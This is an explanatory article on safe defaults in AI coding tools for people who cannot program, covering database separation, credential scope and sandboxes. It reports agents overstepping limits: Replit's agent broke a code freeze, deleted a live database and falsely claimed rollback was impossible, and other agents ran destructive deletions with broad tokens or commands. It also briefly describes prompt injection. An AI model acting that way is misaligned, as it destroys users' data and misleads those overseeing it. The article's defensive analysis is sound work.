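# Safe defaults in AI coding tools for people who cannot program

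## Who uses these tools, and what can go wrong for them?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes computer code, runs commands, edits files, changes databases and can put a finished program on the internet. Professional programmers adopted these systems first, and people who have never programmed followed, since anyone can direct an agent in ordinary language. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, named this practice "vibe coding" in February 2025, meaning that the person accepts the AI's code without looking at it very closely. The term has since widened. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any software development in which natural language is the main interface, whether by a professional using a code editor or a non-programmer chatting with a website.

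A non-programmer user is a person who directs a coding agent but cannot tell what its code or commands will do by reading them. Such a person is unlikely to correct a dangerous setting, because she doesn't know that it exists. Her safety therefore depends largely on the default, the setting that applies when the user has chosen nothing. An unsafe default puts her at risk without her having agreed to it.

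### One session with a coding agent

One user might be the owner of a bicycle repair shop who has always taken bookings by phone. She opens an app builder, a hosted service such as Replit or Lovable that turns plain-language requests into a running web app. She asks for a page where customers can book a repair and another where she can see the bookings.

The agent starts by writing code, and within a few minutes it may have created several dozen files covering the look of the page, the booking form and the rules for which hours are free. The builder shows her a preview of the page next to the chat. She can also ask to see the files, but they wouldn't help her much.

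To store the bookings, the agent creates a database with one row per booking and columns for name, phone number and time. It also has to decide who can read those rows. The preview looks the same whether the agent has restricted them to the owner or left them open to everyone.

Next she asks for confirmation emails. The app needs an account with an email service to send them, so she pastes in a long string of characters that the service gave her. The string is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets a program use a service. Anyone who holds it can send mail in the shop's name. The agent also uses a more powerful credential, the one for the database, which she has never seen because the builder created it for her.

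The agent then tests the app. It invents six customers, books repairs for them, reads the error messages, changes the code and tries again. Jha and colleagues say this loop, in which the software feeds errors and failed tests back to the model, is what lets agents work through long tasks with little human input.

Finally she presses a button to publish, and the builder gives the app a public address that anyone can open. From then on, the app should have a development copy for building and testing, and a separate production copy that is live and holds real people's data. The six invented customers belong in development. If both copies share a database, the invented customers are mixed in with the real ones, and when she types "clear out the test bookings" three weeks later, the agent starts deleting rows in the database her business depends on.

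The shop owner has not approved a single line of code. Jha and colleagues sort the use of coding agents into six levels of autonomy, numbered zero to five, and identify the moves to levels three and four as important for security. At level three, the agent starts running commands itself, so a mistake can damage the machine it runs on. At level four, the human stops approving individual steps and reviews only the outcome, by which time a flaw may already have reached shared systems. A professional might take months to work up to level four, but the shop owner was more or less there from her first prompt, and she reviews the outcome only by booking a repair to see if it works.

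### App builders, local agents and desktop assistants

With an app builder, the code, the database and the public address are all on the vendor's servers. The agent can wreck the app, but it cannot reach the owner's laptop. The vendor controls the whole setup, so it can choose the default settings for every customer at once.

Local agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, run on the user's own computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents on company machines, describes such tools as running with the developer's own privileges. Unless something limits it, an agent can therefore open, change or delete whatever the logged-in person can. On the shop owner's computer, that would include files unrelated to bicycle repairs, such as the tax folder, family photos and saved passwords.

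Desktop assistants do office work such as sorting invoices, filling in spreadsheets and drafting contracts. Claude's Cowork mode is one, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work does similar multi-step jobs. *Detecting Shadow AI* finds that such tools are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers. They don't look like programming tools, but they run on the same underlying software. The Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) reports in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* that at its September 2026 developer conference, OpenAI released the code of the agent framework that runs its coding agent Codex, ChatGPT Work and its personal agent Dots. So a person who asks an assistant to tidy a folder may be running a coding agent without knowing it.

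The categories of tool overlap. Codex, for example, can now continue a task in the cloud after the user closes the laptop, so it is a local agent for only part of the job.

### How many users, and how many cannot program

Nearly all the usage figures come from the vendors. Verna (2026), who runs growth at Lovable, reported in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* in November 2026 that people were creating 1.2 million new projects there a week and that their apps received more than a billion visits a month. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), published in August, gave a total of more than 60 million projects since the launch in November 2024. Projects are often just experiments, though. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected several thousand web apps that AI had written almost entirely and found that about 11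 percent were live on the public internet.

Replit has disclosed more than 50 million users, according to Sramana Mitra's *Replit's Next Billion-Dollar Opportunity* (2026). The figure is little help in estimating how many people who cannot program use Replit. The company began in 2016 as a way for developers to write code in a browser, so the total probably includes many people who can program.

OpenAI's user numbers have grown fastest. Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported that seven weeks later Codex and the newly launched ChatGPT Work together had passed 10 million. By the end of September the two had more than 35 million, according to press reports such as IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*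 (2026).

It is harder to say how many of these people cannot program. The best-known figure is in Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which puts 80 percent of the people building on the platform in "self-identified non-technical roles". The company drew on its own usage data and a survey of users in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* points out that nobody has audited the result. The figure also describes jobs, and a founder or designer may read code easily. Still, Lovable had reported more than eight million users by early 2026, and 80 percent of that would be over six million people.

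OpenAI estimated in June that about 20 percent of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast. Applying that share to the September figure of 35 million gives seven million. The true number is likely higher, because ChatGPT Work is meant for office tasks. None of these figures counts the people who cannot read a command, which is the number that matters here, but only a very large error would bring the total below several million.

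### A command that looks like any other

Suppose the shop owner had used a local agent and kept the booking app on the computer in the shop. One morning the page freezes and she asks the agent to restart it. The agent runs this:

`docker compose down -v`

Docker is a widely used program that runs apps and their databases in isolated packages. The command `docker compose down` stops the app and leaves its stored data in place. Adding `-v` also deletes the attached storage, which in a common set-up holds the database's contents. When the agent restarts the app after running the command with `-v`, the page loads and the form works, but the calendar is empty.

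Nothing in the line looks like a warning, and the word "delete" doesn't appear. In many other commands, `-v` harmlessly asks for more detailed messages or a version number, and in a different Docker command it attaches storage. Programmers routinely run this command on a development copy to get a clean start. Even if the owner looked all this up, to judge the risk she would also need to know which copy the agent was working on, where that copy kept its data, and whether another copy of the data existed.

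At this point, many tools would give her a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. The prompt would show the line above and a button. A snapshot would help her more, because it is a saved state of the files or the database that she can restore. If the tool had taken one that morning, she would lose only a few minutes.

### What a professional has around the agent

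A professional programmer may well misread that command too, but she has safeguards that don't depend on her catching the mistake when the agent makes it. Her code is under version control, which records every change and lets her recover any earlier version. Scheduled backups copy her database to another machine. She tries changes out in a test environment with invented customers. Before new code goes live, a colleague reads it, usually as a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that waits for someone's approval.

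The shop owner has only the safeguards the vendor has given her. She can't easily add the others herself, because she would first have to know that version control doesn't normally cover the contents of a database, or that a backup on the same disk may be lost with the original.

Even people who can program may struggle to check an agent's work. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed a small group of programming students who had built applications with agents, about half of whom had been programming for three to five years. While 61 percent believed they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, only 36 percent believed they could assess whether the generated code was correct. These figures measure the students' beliefs, not their tested ability, but they suggest that people learn to direct an agent before they learn to check its work, and that a fair number of people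 who can program should, for some purposes, be grouped with the shop owner.

People who cannot program no longer fall behind in getting software to work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks in Claude Code at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success here means that the person accomplished what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. By that definition, a booking page that takes bookings but also shows them to strangers seems to count as a success.

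### Lost data and exposed data

The empty calendar is an example of one harm, in which the agent destroys or alters the user's own data. In 2025, Replit's agent deleted a user's live database. The calendar's owner will usually notice a deletion by the time the first customer walks in, but an alteration can go unnoticed for longer. If the agent shifts every booking by an hour while trying to fix the time zone, she may spend a week thinking her customers are coming at the wrong time.

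The other harm is that the finished app exposes the data of people who never used the tool, as researchers found with a number of Lovable apps in 2025. The booking page has to read the database to show which hours are free. If the database accepts any query from any visitor, someone can request the whole table and get every name and phone number. The page never displays them, so the owner can test her app all afternoon and see nothing wrong.

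To measure how common such holes are, Deng and colleagues drew 200 live apps at random from their collection, had AI auditors search the code for weaknesses, and checked the candidates by hand. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of them rated high or critical, and 91 percent of the apps had at least one. Failures of access control, where an app lets people read or do things they shouldn't, were among the most common. One app, belonging to a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information. The researchers selected only apps with public source code, based on how much of it AI had written, regardless of who was directing the AI. The 91 percent is therefore not a rate for non-programmers, though it is hard to see why theirs would be lower.

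An older experiment helps to explain the pattern. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 186 requests for features that human programmers had once built insecurely. Each request described what the feature should do but, much like the shop owner's, did not mention security. The best-performing agent, which used a model from 2025, produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. The tasks were hard by design and models have improved a good deal since, so these percentages no longer describe current models. The gap between them is more instructive, because it means that roughly four out of five working solutions had a security flaw that a user would not normally find by trying out the feature.

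Data loss and data leaks also need different remedies. Restoring a snapshot can bring back lost bookings, but it can't undo a leak once a stranger has copied a phone number. The people whose data leaks also did not choose the tool. Lovable says its users build customer databases, HR platforms and online shops, among other things, and all three hold records about customers or staff.

A single mistake can also cause both harms. If the agent writes the database credential into code that every visitor's browser downloads, a stranger can copy it and read the bookings and, if the credential allows it, delete them.

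## How should the agent's workspace be kept apart from live data?

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who start software companies, lost his live database to Replit's agent in 2025. He was building a web app without a developer, and his posts from the time record much of what happened. Within days, Replit began to change how apps on its platform store their data.

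### The July 2025 deletion

According to heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, Replit at the time used the same database for preview, testing and production, so the agent tried out changes to Lemkin's app on live records. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that Lemkin's team had never thought the databases might be the same.

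About a week into the project, Lemkin used written instructions to declare a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. A file of standing instructions required the agent to get explicit permission before making any change and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters.

On 18 July Lemkin reported that the database was gone. heise describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. Such commands change a database to match the structure written in the app's code. As Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* points out, they are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

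The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and this one doesn't account for why the database looked empty before the command ran. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack was unsympathetic, since Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses database changes. But the agent had no access to that guide,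 and a user who directs everything through the agent will naturally ask it first. If Lemkin had believed the answer, he might have lost the data for good.

The next day he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such tools, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. That same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit had begun to separate development from production automatically. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation.

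Accounts differ on how much was at stake. SaaStr describes the data as live business data. heise reports Lemkin as saying that the records were real but the app was a demo, and that his main loss was about 100 hours of work. The Stack thought "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, but that was a separate error. The sceptics are probably right that no customer suffered, but the agent would have had the same access if the app had been running a clinic's appointments.

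### Why the freeze did not hold

At a software company, a freeze usually works because someone locks the code store, which then rejects changes. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, which the model processed along with the code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation each time the agent chose its next step. The instruction made a forbidden command less likely, but nothing blocked such a command once the model produced it. A database checks whether the credential sent with a command allows the operation, and the agent's credential allowed deletion.

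If that credential had allowed only reading, the database would have rejected the deletion, however the model interpreted the instructions Lemkin wrote in capital letters. An enforced limit also helps when the model follows its instructions but is wrong about the facts, such as which of the shop's bookings are tests.

Newer models do follow instructions better. Lemkin was using Claude Sonnet 4, apparently because of cost and speed, and that model is now several generations old. Instructions are also the only way to convey most of what a user wants, since no database permission can express "keep the page simple". But on a platform with millions of users, even a very rare failure will happen to somebody fairly often.

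Lemkin concluded that anyone who uses an agent must know exactly what data it can touch, because the agent will touch that data. A professional can act on that advice, but the vendor has to limit the agent's access for the shop owner.

Masad also promised a planning mode, in which the user can discuss the app with the agent without the agent changing anything. This would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during his freeze. SaaStr doubted that it amounted to a true freeze. I think that doubt is fair, because a user who leaves the mode to fix one typo is again relying on instructions to keep the agent from changing anything else.

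### Replit's two databases

The separation that Masad announced began as a beta test in July 2025. At the start of August, Replit (2025) redesigned its database screen to make the two copies easier to tell apart. According to Replit's *December 05, 2025* (2025), the new database became the default for all new apps in December, nearly five months after the deletion.

If the shop owner starts her booking app on Replit today, the platform immediately creates a free development database, where the agent can add, change and delete tables. When she first publishes the app, Replit creates a second database for production if the development database contains data. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes how the company keeps the two apart.

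Each database has its own connection address, a line of text that includes the database's location and password. The app's code looks up this address under the name `DATABASE_URL`. That name is set to the development database's address in the workspace, including every session the agent runs there, and to the production database's address in the published app. The code can therefore stay the same in both places, and nobody has to remember to switch. If the agent ran `db:push` in her workspace, the command would affect the development database, with its six invented customers.

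The agent can still answer questions about the live app. If the owner asks how many repairs she has on Saturday, it can query a read replica, a read-only copy of the live data that Replit keeps up to date. The newest bookings may take a moment to appear. The replica protects the bookings from deletion but does little to prevent leaks, because the agent can still read every customer's name and phone number.

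The owner can still edit live rows herself, but production opens in read-only mode, and she has to turn on a switch labelled "Enable Editing" first.

New features often need new tables or columns, which reach production when she publishes again. Replit compares the structure of the two databases and works out which changes would make production match development. It flags any that could remove data and applies the changes only after she approves. This step is called a migration. A conventional program, drizzle-kit, carries it out, so the agent never needs permission to write to production.

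The migration copies tables, columns and row-level security policies (the rules that decide which rows each visitor may read or change), but not the rows themselves. It also does not copy functions or triggers, which are small programs stored in the database, so an app that depends on them can work in development and malfunction once it is live.

### A renamed column

Say the shop has 400 real bookings, each with a number in a column named `phone`. The owner asks the agent to change "phone" to "mobile" because customers keep giving her their landlines. The agent changes the form and, for consistency, renames the column in the development database. The six invented customers keep their numbers, and the preview looks right.

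She presses publish. Replit's comparison finds a `phone` column in production and a `mobile` column in development. Two different sets of commands would make the structures match. One keeps the data:

`ALTER TABLE bookings RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;`

The other deletes the old column and creates an empty one:

`ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN phone;`

`ALTER TABLE bookings ADD COLUMN mobile text;`

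A rename produces the same finished structure as a deletion and replacement, so a program that compares only structures cannot determine which one she meant. According to the documentation of Sadie, a small software project that uses the same Drizzle tools, the push command treats the change as a deletion and drops the data. Replit's publishing step instead asks the user to confirm the rename, which keeps the numbers, and Replit warns that the data is lost if she doesn't.

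She may well answer wrongly, because she asked for a new label on a form and may not know that her app has columns. A wrong answer leaves 400 mobile numbers blank in the live database, even though the agent never touched it. The page still loads and new bookings arrive with their mobile numbers, so she finds the blanks only when she needs to ring someone about a bent wheel. She could restore the database to an earlier point, by default within the last seven days, but she would lose the bookings made since then.

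After Replit validates the migration, the owner can catch the mistake before publishing by creating a publish preview, a temporary, isolated copy of the production environment with the changes already applied. Replit advises users to check there that existing data has survived and that new fields contain what they expect. She will see the missing numbers if she opens last week's bookings in the preview, but not if she only makes a new booking, as she did in her earlier tests. The preview is also optional, so it protects only people who think to create one.

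Professionals avoid the problem by renaming live columns in stages. PlanetScale's *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes* gives the usual method: add the new column, have the app write to both, copy the old values across, switch the app to reading the new column, stop writing to the old one, and then delete it. Each step is a separate release. For the shop, it would be easier to change the word on the form and leave the column's name alone. An agent could do that by default without customers noticing.

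A proposed deletion can surprise even the user who built the app. In a Replit forum thread, *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reported that publishing would drop a column from each of three tables. The columns prevented duplicate transactions and worked in development. The user suspected that Replit was comparing against an outdated record of the structure, and had been waiting nine days for support. The warning was useful here because the user knew what an `idempotency_key` was for. The shop owner would have seen three lines of jargon to get past before she could publish her app.

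### Live data outside the split

Replit can separate only the databases it manages, and some users have connected outside ones. In *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, a forum user recalls signing up with the database company Neon because Replit had offered only a development database. Users save an outside database's address in the app's Secrets, where Replit stores credentials, and an address saved there as `DATABASE_URL` can override the built-in one. If the agent's sessions and the published app then use the same outside database, the agent is again working on live data, as it was in July 2025.

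But an outside database is not always riskier. One user in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* had kept data with another provider, Supabase, where the agent could only write instructions for the user to apply by hand. The risk depends on whether the agent holds a credential that can change the live data. The owner could also give it one by accident, because Replit lets her reveal the production database's address, which includes the password. Replit warns her not to paste it into a chat.

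Replit users can copy an app by forking or "remixing" it. Under the earlier system, the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used one database. Someone who copied an app to experiment safely could have damaged the original's data.

Replit shut those shared databases down on 8 June 2026. In July 2025 it had said that existing apps would move to the new arrangement without any action by their users, and for most apps the later upgrade was automatic. But Replit's *Shared database migration* tells owners of affected copies to compare two addresses and, if the data they need is missing from their own database, to export it and import it with typed commands. Another warning is that copying development data into production overwrites whatever is already there. Owners who did nothing risked downtime or permanent data loss. The shutdown fixed a real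 safety problem, but it required people who had chosen a tool that needs no programming to do a database administrator's work by a deadline.

The split also doesn't limit what the agent's code can do once it is published. A published app has to be able to change production data to do things like save a booking. If the agent writes a start-up routine that deletes old records, the routine will run on real records as soon as the owner publishes the app. Another user in the same forum thread describes a similar case, an app that runs its own database changes on production every time it starts.

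### What separation costs

Separate development and production databases can differ, which can complicate publishing. The user with the start-up routine had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. The difference was intentional, but Replit's publishing step treated it as a conflict and offered to resolve it. The user could not tell whether pressing "Submit" would alter the live database or whether an existing setting prevented that. In *Failed to check for database diff*, the comparison crashed and the user could not publish updates, even though the live database was working.

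There is no safe "synchronise" button for development and production databases, though one forum user asked for something like it. Longoria (2025) explains why in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*. Programmers can merge two versions of their code because code is text, but there is no safe general way to merge two databases that have changed independently. For example, if booking number 41 is an invented customer in development and a real one in production, no general rule can decide which to keep.

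Longoria, who works for Neon, describes replacing one database with a copy of the other instead. Copying development over production erases any bookings customers made in the meantime. Copying production over development gives the agent realistic data, but its next test may send confirmation emails to real people. Replit avoids both problems by moving only the structure, but this leaves the agent with invented data.

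Invented data is usually too clean. The six test customers each have a different, neatly typed phone number. If the agent adds a rule that no two bookings may share a number, it will work in development but may fail in production, because real customers come back for a second repair. Replit warns of similar trouble when a new required field is missing from old rows, or when existing values don't fit a column's new type. A preview on a migrated copy of production can expose such problems before they affect customers, which is a good reason to run one automatically.

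It can also be hard for users to tell which database they are looking at. Replit introduced its new labels before it had separated development data from live data. *Development Database?* reports finding the label "Development Database" above data that real customers were using, and asks where the production database is. Even now, a setting in the workspace can read `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while the workspace uses the development database, because the setting describes Replit's own platform. Replit's instructions for checking which database an app uses have four steps, including comparing part of two connection addresses. The user can also paste in a ready-made request for the agent to check, which is easier but requires trusting the agent's report.

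The shop owner might run into this with her third-week request to "clear out the test bookings". Suppose she copied the development data into production when she first published, so the six invented customers are in both. The agent deletes them from development and reports that it has finished, but her live calendar still shows all six. Unless the agent explains that it cannot change production, the tool looks broken to her. She can open the production database, turn on editing and remove the rows by hand, but then only her own care protects the real bookings next to them.

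## What should an agent be able to reach before anyone grants it more?

On Replit, the agent's mistakes don't damage live bookings because the address and password in its workspace open only the development database. The permission scope of an agent or a credential is the set of files, services and operations it can reach. A vendor can narrow that scope by restricting folders, credentials, network addresses or kinds of operation.

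For a local agent, the most important default is which folders it can reach. If the bicycle shop owner keeps her booking app in one folder, the agent needs access to that folder but not to the tax folder beside it.

What a credential allows depends on the service that issued it. The shop's email key lets a program send messages, and might also let it delete the whole mailing list. An agent that finds the key in a file can do everything the key allows, whatever the owner wanted it for.

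The agent uses network addresses to contact outside computers. The booking app has to reach the email service and perhaps a few sites that supply ready-made code. If the agent can reach every address, it can send the customer list to any of them.

The operations are reading, writing and deleting. The agent only has to read to count Saturday's repairs, but it has to write to add a form. Hardly any job in the shop requires permanent deletion. But permission to write carries much of the same danger as permission to delete, because an agent can overwrite a full file with an empty one.

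### Least privilege without a list of privileges

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access that the current task requires. In a company, an administrator usually works out what that access is. The shop owner would have to do this herself. She knows she wants to send confirmation emails, but she could not work out that this might require one key that can send but not delete, one network address, and write access to two files.

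She could ask the agent for it, but agents tend to suggest too much access. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-making prototype that a non-programmer in marketing at Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, built with AI tools. The AI had given the prototype's service account (an account that a program uses) a role that let it create new credentials and reach databases far beyond what the videos needed. The company's engineers caught this before they ran the code.

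Koul and colleagues advise builders to stop and ask why whenever a tool suggests a broad permission. This advice helps only people who can judge the answer. When the engineers challenged the AI in the same project over another risky suggestion, it replied that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. The shop owner would probably have accepted the first reply.

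For a user who cannot program, least privilege has to mean that the vendor chooses a narrow starting scope and the tool asks for more access in terms she can judge, such as "Let this app send email from the shop's address?" If she says yes, the tool can translate her answer into access to a key, an address and two files.

### The token that deleted PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. News accounts conflict, partly because the founder, Jer Crane, published his statement before he got the data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) mistakenly treats the code editor Cursor as a product of Railway, which hosted the database. However, Crane's and Railway's own statements agree on most points.

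In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's contents. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a Railway token that the company had created for adding and removing web domains. It used that token to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.

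The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, as was the "panic" that Replit's agent reported, but it matches what happened, since the agent was working in staging and the volume belonged to production.

Both sides say the token could do practically anything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, explains that the token was "account scoped", the broadest of four levels of access. A token can instead be limited to one workspace, or to one project and, if necessary, a single environment within it. The narrowest level is a login through which the user grants an outside app particular permissions.

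Crane had complained that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. He seems to have been wrong about environments, and a staging-only token would presumably have failed on the production volume. But PocketOS needed its token for domains, which may well have belonged to production, so even a carefully chosen token might have been able to delete the database. The three kinds of token that Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they give access to, and he mentions none that can only change domains. A limit on the kind of operation would have stopped the agent in any environment.

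Crane also says he had no idea the token was so powerful. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access. Crane runs a software company and had written safety rules for the agent, so a non-programmer could hardly have done better.

The two statements differ most on the backups. Crane wrote, citing Railway's documentation, that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers waited at the counter. Abdelwahab does not say where the ordinary backups were stored. He says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's request made the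 backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, dated 27 April, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes, and Leib quotes Crane giving the same figure. That half hour began only when Cooper and Crane got in touch, after Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

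If Crane had deleted the volume by hand on Railway's website, he would have had 48 hours to change his mind. The agent used an older route meant for programs, where deletion was immediate.

### A backup in August and a test copy in September

In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer, but it deleted the developer's profile folder and then apologised for a typo. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, which relies on the developer's Reddit post, attributes the error to confusion over how folder locations are written. Windows writes the folder that holds users' files as `C:\Users\`, but the agent was apparently using a Unix-style command line, where the same folder appears as `/c/Users/`. It mistook the unfamiliar form for a misplaced backup and ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder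 and everything in it without asking, on the developer's profile folder.

To make a backup, an agent has to read the user's files and write to one new place. It doesn't need to change or delete the originals. If the agent had been limited to reading the profile and writing to an empty backup folder, the same mistaken command would have failed or, at worst, deleted a backup the agent had just made.

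The September deletion was larger and harder to foresee. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the developer's account. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror of a project, a second copy of its files used for testing. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first.

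The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed each link and deleted the files it led to, which were the working project. A safe script would have removed only the links.

The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 belonged to the mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live. The deletion took 103 seconds, or roughly 540 files a second, so nobody could have stopped it by watching the screen. It also damaged the project's version history, which was stored in the same place, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the numbers, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original post has since disappeared from Reddit.

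The task required changes only to the mirror. If the agent had been able to write and delete only there, the developer would have seen an error message and perhaps lost some files from the mirror, a copy the agent was about to replace anyway.

### What the operating system checks

A program can delete a file only by sending a request to the operating system. Normally the system checks only whether the logged-in person may delete that file. A local agent runs with that person's permissions, so the system nearly always allows the deletion. A sandbox adds another check. The operating system attaches a list of permitted locations to the program when it starts, applies the same list to any program the first one launches, and refuses requests for anything outside the list.

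An agent might try to delete `mirror\data\prices.csv`, where `data` is a junction into the live project. The path suggests that the file is in the mirror, but the operating system follows the junction to the live folder. If the sandbox permits changes only in the mirror, the deletion fails, whether or not the agent knew about junctions.

The agent in September had no such check. It had a script and a folder name, and it treated everything under that name as part of the copy. A boundary that exists only in the agent's understanding can fail whenever the agent's information is wrong, and this can happen in many ways on a file system. Docker, the company behind the container software, recounts a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. On Unix-style systems, `~` is shorthand for the user's home folder,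 so the command began deleting the home folder instead.

Rules about which commands an agent may run have a related weakness. Claude Code checks such rules against the text of a command before the command runs, so a rule that forbids `rm` does not block deletions inside a script called `refresh-mirror`. Claude Code also has a sandbox, and Anthropic points out that its limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

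A broad credential lets an agent bypass the sandbox, because the deletion happens on somebody else's computer. Railway's servers accepted the deletion request because the token allowed `volumeDelete`, even though PocketOS had made the token for domains and the agent was supposed to be in staging. A sandbox on the laptop could have hidden the file that contained the token or blocked the connection to Railway. Once it allowed access to both, it could not normally distinguish a domain change from a deletion, because both requests would be encrypted and sent to the same address.

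This is one reason to restrict files and network together. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives another, which is the risk of prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. If the agent has unrestricted network access, those instructions can make it send out the user's private keys. If only the network is restricted, the agent can alter files to escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

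### The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cowork

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the user turns it on by typing `/sandbox`. It works on macOS and Linux but not directly on Windows, where Anthropic tells users to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. The two people who lost files in August and September used Windows. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default.

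Once the sandbox is on, commands can write to the folder where the user started Claude Code, its subfolders and a temporary folder. They can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, and Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to hide. The list of permitted network addresses starts empty, so in the ordinary mode the user gets a prompt the first time a command tries to reach a new address.

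These defaults would have given only limited protection in the three incidents. They would have let an agent read the PocketOS token, and a developer who uses Railway every day would probably have already approved Railway's address. In the September incident, the result would have depended on where the developer started the agent. If that was the live project's folder, the sandbox would have given the agent access to the 48,218 files and most of the version history.

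Beginners can easily make the boundary too wide. A new terminal window usually opens in the user's home folder. If the shop owner starts Claude Code there, her home folder becomes the working folder, and a sandbox would let commands change the booking app, the tax folder and the family photos.

The sandbox also covers only the commands Claude runs. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests isolating all of these together by running Claude Code itself in a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own disk. This is sound advice for engineers, but most people who cannot read a command would have trouble setting up either one.

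OpenAI's Codex has several levels of access. In workspace-write mode, the agent can change files in its working folder, while Full Access mode removes the sandbox. In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and databases without being asked. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that every reported case had occurred in Full Access mode. This suggests that sandboxes help but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published how many people use each mode, and those who choose Full Access may also give their agents riskier work.

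A later report doesn't fit the pattern. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user wrote that a friend installed and first used Codex on a Mac on 22 September, and that everything in the friend's Documents folder vanished that day except a folder that Codex creates there. The log showed that Codex was in workspace-write mode, which is supposed to limit its changes to the workspace. If Codex deleted the files, either the sandbox failed or somebody had made all of Documents the workspace. The report doesn't show which, and it doesn't rule out another program.

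People who use Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, are less likely than programmers to know what a deletion command does. Soon after Cowork launched in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, which sells isolation software, Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Davidov's limit was only an instruction, like the code freeze on Replit. A sandbox that permits or forbids whole folders could not have enforced it if the photos and the temporary files were in the same place. A ban on permanent deletion would have protected the photos wherever they were.

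### When the boundary breaks the task

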